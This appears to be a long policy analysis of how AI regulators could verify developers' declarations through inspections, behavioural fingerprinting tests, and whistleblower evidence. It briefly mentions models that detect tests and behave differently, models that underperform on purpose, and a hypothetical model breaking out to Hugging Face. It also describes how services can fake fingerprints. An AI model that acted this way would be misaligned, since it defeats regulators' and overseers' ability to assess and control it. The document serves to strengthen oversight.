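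Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to 108 hours can pass between inspectors' arrival in a country for a challenge inspection and their entry to the site. With that much warning, an AI developer could delete its logs and weights, but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment unnoticed. Such an inspection would therefore be better at showing that an undeclared data centre existed than at showing what the developer had trained there.

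An AI regulator could avoid some of the political difficulty by also choosing sites at random from all buildings with a large enough power supply. A visit would then not be an accusation, and the regulator would not have to reveal a source to justify it. It could include sites it already suspected without identifying them. Regular visits would also give developers a reason to expect one, which they would not have if the regulator never used its right to inspect.

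## What tests of a deployed model reveal about its development

A developer that keeps inspectors out of its data centres still has to let customers use its product. A regulator can therefore buy access to a model, question it and try to work out from the answers how the developer made it. Such tests look for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in a model's outputs that helps identify the model or its origin. Researchers built most of them to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model or copy a competitor's. A regulator could use them to ask four questions about a released model:

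- Is it the model that the developer tested?
- Did the developer derive it from another model?
- Did the developer train it on particular data?
- Is it too capable for the training compute the developer declared?

The tests are most reliable for the question about identity and least reliable for the one about compute.

### Whether customers get the model the developer tested

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt in many ways. A two-sample test measures whether two sets of answers differ by more than this randomness would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a version that works as follows:

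1. Send 25 prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each.
2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Add the average agreement among the reference answers to the average agreement among the service's answers, then subtract twice the average agreement between the two sets. The result is the distance between them.
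4. Mix all the answers together, deal them into two random groups and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. If only 3 of 1,000 random shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

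At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for alterations such as watermarks or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the extra training was on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for a regulator that wants to know whether a developer trained a model further after its safety tests.

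In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, comparing their outputs with those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services failed, and the outputs of some differed from the reference as much as a completely different model's would. Failing did not prove that a company had swapped the model, because quantisation or a software error could have had the same effect.

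Later research found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantisation of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model run by reputable companies, apparently because the companies used different software.

A rank-based test needs fewer answers from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) summarises it, the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a reference copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by its probability under the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) stresses that the prompts should look like ordinary customers' questions, so that a dishonest company cannot recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

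Honest companies also run the same model with different amounts of randomness, penalties for repetition and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to tolerate these differences. The software scores how unlikely each of 200 answers is to come from the claimed model and corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still extremely unlikely and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold of between five and eight, depending on the model and settings.

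The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a different model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. In a comparison on short answers, the two-sample and rank-based tests detected none of the 10% substitutions when adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation.

The test did worst in the case most relevant to a regulator, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The test detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. A developer that sold a slightly different version from the one it had tested might be just as hard to catch. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, which the European Commission can demand but many regulators cannot.

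A regulator without the weights can check whether a model has changed since an official test by saving a sample of its answers that day and comparing later answers with it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, using prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two tokens. When the randomness setting is at its minimum, a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model stops giving one of the two answers. Five such prompts, asked three times each, are enough for a check.

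In a controlled benchmark, the method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.9), compared with 50% for guessing. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One company confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

At that rate, a regulator would receive many alarms. An alarm also doesn't show whether the developer fixed a safety problem, trained the model further or only changed its software. But the regulator would know when to ask, and a developer that has declared no update would have to explain what changed.

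A regulator may want to identify a model that a service leaves unnamed or names falsely. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprints 165 models from answers one token long. With about 120 questions, its identity check wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine matches and wrongly accepted 10.6% of false ones. The full set of questions reduced both rates to 7.3%. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that measurements dated 23 August 2026 linked an anonymous model called Ox Alpha to GLM-5.3, a line of models from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The company confirmed the link three days later.

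Unofficial resellers often fail tests of whether they provide the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 resold services that claimed to provide well-known models. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, but the versions sold by three resellers scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues caution that a matching fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that a reseller may switch models after passing a test.

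### Whether a developer derived one model from another

A provenance test can show that a supposedly new model is a modified copy of an older one. It might also reveal that two products are unusually similar because they share a base model the developer never declared.

A test of whether one model was derived from another needs unrelated models for comparison, because any two competent models will agree on some prompts, such as the ending of a common proverb. Suppose a suspect model chooses the same next word as its possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while none of ten unrelated models matches the suspect on more than 500. Chance would rarely produce such a lead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this comparison, which works because a fine-tuned model usually remains closer to its parent than to other models. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect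 model, but it assumes that nobody has altered the model or the service to evade the test.

Distillation is harder to detect because the student need not share any of the teacher's weights. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the outputs of known teachers and tried to identify each teacher from four candidates. Relying on the probability that the finished student assigned to each candidate's text was often less accurate than guessing. They then measured how much that probability had increased since an earlier version of the same student. This identified the right teacher for all 19 students.

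A regulator could rarely repeat this test on a closed model, because the test requires an earlier version of the model and the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The experiments also covered only student models that had a single teacher, used in the last stage of training. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused competitors of distilling its models.

If a developer watermarks its model's outputs with a hidden statistical pattern, a model trained on those outputs may inherit the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for this and measures how often the test wrongly flags models that had not learned from the watermarked one. These false-positive rates matched the chosen thresholds, so a 5% threshold wrongly flags about one in 20 such models. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove a watermark.

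A 5% false-positive rate is too high for a regulator that has no particular teacher in mind. If it compared a model with 20 possible teachers, none of which was the real one, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false match, assuming the comparisons were independent. It can set a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more real cases.

### The accusation against Moonshot

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and said that information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

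This evidence came from Anthropic's customer records, not from tests of the Kimi models. If the records are accurate, they are good evidence of who asked the questions, but they don't show whether Moonshot trained a model on the answers or how much such training improved it. The announcement describes the records without reproducing them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

The dispute escalated in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make its new Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports researchers' objections that the accusation lacked evidence. A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. The two-week gap makes it implausible that Moonshot trained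 all of K3 on Fable 5's answers, but it doesn't rule out a short final round of training on them or earlier use of other Claude models.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's uneven abilities could be a sign of distillation. The model nearly matched leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in an independent British test of its cyber capabilities. This is weak evidence, because a developer could produce the same pattern without distillation by concentrating on the popular benchmarks.

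Moonshot has published K3's weights, so outsiders could try Rawat and colleagues' method on it, using an earlier Kimi model for comparison. A match would need careful interpretation, because American and Chinese developers train on each other's outputs. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model. If K2.5 had been trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling could have picked up some of Claude's traits even if Thinking Machines had never used Claude.

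China's commerce ministry called American allegations of distillation groundless in September (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Three weeks later, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A regulator investigating such a case would want the accuser's records, a test of the accused model, and the accused developer's list of training data. If all three supported the same conclusion, the case would be much stronger than any either side has made in public.

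### Whether a developer used particular data

A developer may promise to leave some data out of training, such as dangerous biology papers or the questions in a safety test. A membership test tries to check this from the model's behaviour. Training makes a model assign a higher probability to the text it learns from, so the test compares the probability the model assigns to a passage with the probabilities it assigns to passages that were not in its training data.

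Tests of whether a particular text was in a model's training data often fail on large models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and a known training dataset. In most settings, the tests barely did better than guessing. One reason is that developers train on so much text, and repeat it so few times, that a single passage has little effect on the model. The other is that text in the training data overlaps with text outside it. For instance, a particular news story may be absent from the training data, but other stories that quote the same speech may be included.

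More elaborate tests help only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for comparison, which would be far too expensive at frontier scale. Even on models with at most a billion parameters, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.86 for a method for detecting distillation data. On pre-training data, the same method scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

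A regulator is more likely to detect that a model was trained on a whole collection of documents than on a single passage, because weak signals from many passages can be combined. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) reports success with this approach after tests on shorter passages had failed. If a test has an AUC of only 0.6 on single paragraphs, and the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging the scores of 100 paragraphs raises the AUC to about 0.99. Paragraphs from the same collection are not fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

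The unseen passages must also closely resemble the suspect ones. If they are newer, for example, the model may assign them lower probability only because they mention recent events. A regulator that writes its own safety test could avoid this problem by preparing two equivalent versions of each question and publishing one at random. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions, its developer very likely trained it on them.

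Most membership tests also need token probabilities, which companies usually withhold. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses only the text of the model's answers and performs about as well as tests that use probabilities. But those tests are unreliable, so the method can't replace the developer's own data records.

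### Whether a model is too capable for its declared compute

When developers train a series of increasingly large models, the models' errors in predicting text usually fall along a smooth curve as training compute rises. This relationship is called a scaling law. A regulator could try to use the curve to estimate a model's training compute from its performance.

In a simple version, the error is proportional to compute^(−b). If b is 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the error by only about 3%. A model with a 5% lower error would therefore appear to have used 2.8 times as much compute, even if the improvement came from cleaner data. The gap in the earlier 60-day example was about as large, so performance alone could not show whether a developer had hidden that much work or used better data. Customers usually can't measure the prediction error, so a regulator would have to rely on benchmark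 scores, which are an even rougher guide.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. At the rate Barnett cites, a model released in December could match one from the previous December with a third of the compute. Moonshot has said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A regulator should therefore compare a model only with others from about the same date, and even then a new method might explain any difference between them.

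Distillation makes a model's performance an even weaker guide to its training compute, because a student model benefits from the teacher's training compute, which the EU's rules exclude from the student's total. The student may therefore perform far better than its declared compute suggests, even when the declaration is correct. Erben and colleagues add that models can now improve their answers by using more compute while answering.

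A developer's own scaling experiments would be a better yardstick than an industry-wide curve because they reflect its methods. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal to make developers predict their models' test results before full training begins. The aim is to check whether developers understand their models, but a model that far exceeded its forecast would also give the regulator a reason to ask about undeclared training. A dishonest developer could avoid such questions by inflating its forecast.

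Performance can still help a regulator choose which declarations to examine first. If a model performs as though it was trained with ten times its declared compute, the regulator has good reason to ask for invoices and records of any teacher models. A poor score is weaker evidence that the declaration is accurate, since the developer may have trained the model inefficiently or made it underperform on purpose.

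### When the product behaves differently in a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a test, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although it had met the limit in a laboratory.

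The researchers' results, published in May 2014, showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

An AI developer could send a regulator's questions to a safer model than the one its customers use. Mei and colleagues cite research showing that a service can fake a model's fingerprint. The model may also behave differently when tested, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A regulator could send the same prompts through its official account and through ordinary customer accounts, then apply a two-sample test to the answers. This requires no access to the model's weights, and a clear difference would show that the developer treats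 the regulator differently from its customers. It would not detect a model that recognised the test from the questions and behaved the same way in both accounts.

The West Virginia researchers could test the cars because ordinary people could buy or rent them, but outsiders have no such access to a model that a developer uses only internally. The developer might have used such a model to train a released one, but a provenance test can't confirm this without samples of the internal model's outputs. Frequent updates cause a similar problem for released models, because the developer may have withdrawn a version by the time a regulator suspects that something was wrong with it. Only saved answers or weights can then show how that version behaved.

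### Why uranium particles are better evidence of the past

Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the microscopic particles the cloths pick up. This technique, called environmental sampling, exposed undeclared work at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. In 2003, Iran said that it made centrifuge parts there but had not tested centrifuges with nuclear material. At first it refused to let the IAEA take samples, and when inspectors returned that August, they found that Iran had extensively renovated the site. Their samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

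Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A particle with a much higher share must have come from enriched material, whatever the site's owner says. Cleaning the building doesn't change the composition of the particles that remain, and inspectors need only a few of them.

The uranium particles proved that somebody had enriched the material, but not that Iran had done so. Iran said that the most highly enriched particles had arrived on imported equipment, and the IAEA later found that its analysis largely supported this.

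A model's answers leave many more possibilities open than an isotope ratio, which can rule out natural uranium. A high benchmark score could result from undeclared compute, better algorithms, cleaner data or a strong teacher model, and no measurement of the answers can rule out all but one of these explanations. The developer can also retrain the model or add a filter between the original training and the regulator's test, and either change may remove the pattern the regulator is looking for.

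The closest equivalents to a particle are records made during training, such as saved weights and logs, provided the regulator received a digest of them at the time.

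## Evidence from employees

A regulator can use saved weights and training logs only if it knows to ask for them, and sometimes it will learn that they exist only from an employee. An employee may also know why the developer did something, which no meter or signed measurement can show. But employees can be wrong, and many who report their employer lose their jobs. Officials in finance, tax enforcement and arms control have decades of experience with both problems.

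### From a tip to proof

In the earlier example, a developer rented 10,000 chips for 60 days and declared about 23 days of training. Bills and power readings could show that the chips were busy for the other 37 days. An engineer could tell the regulator that the chips were training a second model, that a manager had told staff to record the time as exploratory research, and which folder held the project plan.

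The manager's instruction could decide the case because it shows intent. SB 53 excuses a false statement about risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so California's Attorney General may have to show what managers knew when they made the statement.

The engineer's account is a tip that justifies further questions, but the engineer may have seen only part of the project or be repeating a colleague's guess. A careful regulator would first ask for details it can check without alerting the developer, such as the name of the cloud company and the date the run began. It could then use its legal powers to demand the folder. If the plan is there, the regulator can rely on the developer's own document, and the engineer may not have to testify.

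Scher points out that research is difficult and that people benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so even a secret project is likely to leave written records.

### The banker who exposed UBS

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American, worked in Geneva for the Swiss bank UBS, where he helped rich Americans hide money from the IRS. He complained internally after finding a bank document that prohibited much of what he and his colleagues were doing, and resigned in 2005. In 2007 he went to the American authorities and described how UBS bankers travelled to the United States to find clients and how they avoided detection.

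The IRS could not have found the accounts in its own files, because Swiss banks did not report them. An insider's description of the scheme let it ask a court for a "John Doe" summons, which demands records about a group of people whose names the government does not know. In 2009 UBS admitted helping Americans evade tax, paid $780 million and handed over the names of about 250 clients. Later that year UBS agreed to a process for releasing details of about 4,450 accounts. Around 15,000 Americans then declared offshore accounts, many of them at other banks, under an IRS amnesty programme.

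Birkenfeld himself served about two and a half years in prison for conspiracy, after prosecutors said he had held back information about his largest client. In 2012, weeks after his release, the IRS paid him a $104 million reward. The people who know most about a hidden project have often worked on it, so an AI regulator would need to decide in advance how to treat an engineer who reports a training run they helped conceal.

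### Who exposes fraud, and whether rewards help

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they credit employees with about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

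They also found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often claim a share. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain some of this gap, but it is large. Employees had good reason to want compensation, since 82% of those whose names became public were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

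Since 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Bullock and Arnold conclude that insiders are valuable even in a heavily regulated industry, and would be more valuable in AI, where American officials have few other ways to obtain information.

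Rewards also attract worthless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. However, more tips don't necessarily make the serious ones worse. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards in health care had led to more frivolous cases. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos also found in 2021 that after court decisions made False Claims Act rewards more generous, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and a larger share of them ended in a settlement.

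In a laboratory experiment by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020), volunteers played managers, employees and prosecutors. When employees were protected if they believed their report was true, they made more honest reports but also more fraudulent ones, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. Stricter protection, which depended on the facts, reduced the problem. Most proposals for protecting AI employees use the looser standard, because an employee can seldom prove a danger before reporting it. A regulator that adopts it should expect some false claims and have enough staff to sort through them.

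### The laws in force

American law has traditionally protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the example of nuclear energy, whose workers gained protection in 1978. The table compares the main laws that apply to AI developers with the federal bill now before Congress.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
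|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | Employees, but only some for dangers that break no law | Violations of law, or a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
| Article 87 of the EU AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants, plus relatives and helpers | Actual or likely breaches of the Act | Employer, national authorities or the AI Office, and in some cases the public | Set by national law, including interim relief and compensation |
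| New York's general labour law | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

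California's SB 53 gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the developer has broken no law. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

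LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general labour law protects all employees who report violations of SB 53, such as a misleading statement or an unreported incident. This lets an employee confidentially correct a developer's public claims. But it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. Depending on how broadly the term is read, it could include anyone who works on information security or exclude most of a safety team. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the bill covered them.

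Critics disagree about how much a Californian whistleblower could recover. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, objects that SB 53 does not explicitly allow compensation for lost income or emotional distress. LawAI thinks a successful plaintiff would be entitled to damages, but notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 and that a large frontier developer, by definition, has annual revenue of more than $500 million.

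The EU's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's general whistleblowing directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. They may go straight to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities do not act in time or the danger is imminent. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions, without which an anonymous tip that leaves out a date or a file name may be useless.

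According to LawAI, New York's law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person and has no 50-person threshold. Employees must normally try to notify their employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, they expect the employer to destroy evidence.

Little is known about how often AI employees use these channels. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish similar information about reports made through its tool.

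Officials' response to a report may matter more than the legal protection for the employee who made it. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) made this argument before SB 53 passed, and recommended a dedicated hotline or office that could also protect trade secrets. SB 53 instead lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing hotline, which serves all industries. In its later analysis, LawAI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that state officials need more technical expertise to judge such dangers.

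### The federal bill and its proposed amendments

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Congress with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

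Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025. Its best chance of passing may be as part of the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026. Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December.

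Two organisations that work on AI whistleblowing support the bill but proposed changes to it in July 2026, in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Their most important objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The bill protects reports of such a failure when the danger is substantial and specific, so an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

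The amendments would also extend the bill to outside evaluators. A researcher at a testing organisation might notice that a developer had published only its favourable results, but is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. The amended bill would cover anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement. Reports about violations of state AI laws would qualify too, which matters because Congress has passed few AI laws that a developer could break.

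The remaining amendments aim to make retaliation riskier and less effective. If a developer punished an employee within 90 days of a report, the developer would have to prove that the report was not the reason. Courts could order the developer to keep the employee while the case continued. Fines could reach 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, and managers could go to prison. Employees could also go public if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent.

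The presumption would help in disputes like one at OpenAI, where outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and cites alleged discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

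### Why AI employees stay silent

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but Bullock and Arnold note that the law still allowed other developers to propose similar agreements.

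Such agreements can silence people even if no court would enforce them, because employees may not know that or may be unable to afford a lawsuit. The SEC therefore treats the agreement itself as a violation of its Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting the agency. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. They want AI law to include the same rule.

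Equity makes the risk of reporting unusually large. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. Employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company allows it. It is unclear whether the bill's double back pay would include unvested shares, so Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the bill explicitly.

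A share of the fine could offset some of these losses, but neither SB 53 nor Article 87 offers one. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 of the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million, less than a year's pay for that engineer. Under the AI Act, a 3% fine on a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, and the whistleblower would receive €60 million to €180 million. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would still get no reward, since there would be no fine to share.

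Lawful but dangerous conduct is a particular problem in AI because the law lags behind the technology. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model under test could break out and reach Hugging Face, and who told the government. It is unclear whether any existing American law would have protected that person. SB 53 would have protected them only if they were a covered employee and had reasonable cause to expect catastrophic harm.

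Many employees of American developers are also foreigners whose visas depend on their employer. Dismissal could force them to leave the country, and winning a lawsuit two years later would come too late. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work while their case is pending. For employees outside the United States, protection depends on where they work. LawAI notes that SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply only to people whose employment contracts are under California law. An engineer in another country could still send a tip to the AI Office, but might have no remedy at home if the employer found out. For secret government projects, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

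### Projects with few witnesses

A developer can reduce the chance of a leak by telling fewer people. Suppose everyone who understands that a training run is undeclared has a 1% chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If ten know, it is just under 10%. But colleagues share the same contracts and fears, so the true chance for a large team may be lower.

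Evidence from employees depends on how many people know enough to recognise a violation, which may be far fewer than the number who work on a training run. Technicians may see that 10,000 chips are busy without knowing which model the chips are training. Engineers may know which model it is but not what the company's lawyers told the regulator.

A regulator can question a developer's employees directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher proposes similar interviews for AI researchers. He also suggests that developers regularly submit statements in which at least five employees from different divisions attest that no prohibited research is under way. A developer that wanted to lie would have to persuade each signatory to lie or keep that person unaware of the research. Keeping signatories unaware would be harder if the regulator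 chose them and included someone who schedules work on the AI chips.

Automation will leave even fewer employees able to act as witnesses. If AI agents write the code, run the experiments and check the results, a handful of managers could run a project that once needed hundreds of researchers. The agents' logs might record the work in more detail than any employee could remember, but the developer would own them. A regulator that now relies on employees should require developers to preserve those logs before the number of employees falls.

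### The resignations of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His post spread widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access to the company's systems.

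Coxon's warning was a judgement about where the companies were heading, and his experience gives it some weight. But in the quoted statement he names no project, date or document that an official could check, and he does not accuse either company of breaking a particular law. A regulator could not use the statement to prove a violation, though it would be a good reason to interview him.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Someone in that position could probably tell a regulator which test results the company had left out of a report and who decided to omit them, but his public criticism of the culture doesn't include those details.

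A *New York Times* report that Lau and colleagues describe comes closer to what a regulator needs. It said that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the employees gave those warnings in writing, the messages would show who knew about the problem and when. They would also be evidence about the company's conduct, even if the employees' technical judgement was wrong.

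Employees who resign usually lose access to company messages, and taking copies could expose them to a lawsuit over trade secrets. American law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Employees can often avoid the risk of a lawsuit by telling the regulator what a document is called, who wrote it and where the company keeps it. The regulator can then demand the original before the company has a reason to delete it.

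### Insiders in arms control

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, photographed the inside of the plant before he left in 1985. He gave the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in London, which had nuclear scientists study them and question him. In October 1986 the newspaper concluded that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had estimated. The photographs made his account much more convincing because experts could compare the equipment shown with his description of how it worked.

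Days before the article appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, and he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. His evidence led to no inspection of Dimona. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no right to visit the plant.

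Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological research institute, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed that a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, was developing biological weapons in violation of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts denied everything and restricted what they could see. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

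An insider can also produce evidence just by leaving. Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq's government, apparently fearing what he would say, led UN inspectors to a chicken farm where it had stored more than half a million pages of documents, and blamed him for hiding them. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February after being promised safety and died within days.

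False testimony can do great damage when nobody checks it properly. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed on his story but would not let American analysts question him, and the United States used it in 2003 to help justify invading Iraq. Weeks before the invasion, UN inspectors visited the site where he said the trucks drove in and out, and found a wall blocking the route. He later admitted inventing the story.

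## Obtaining evidence when the developer is in another country

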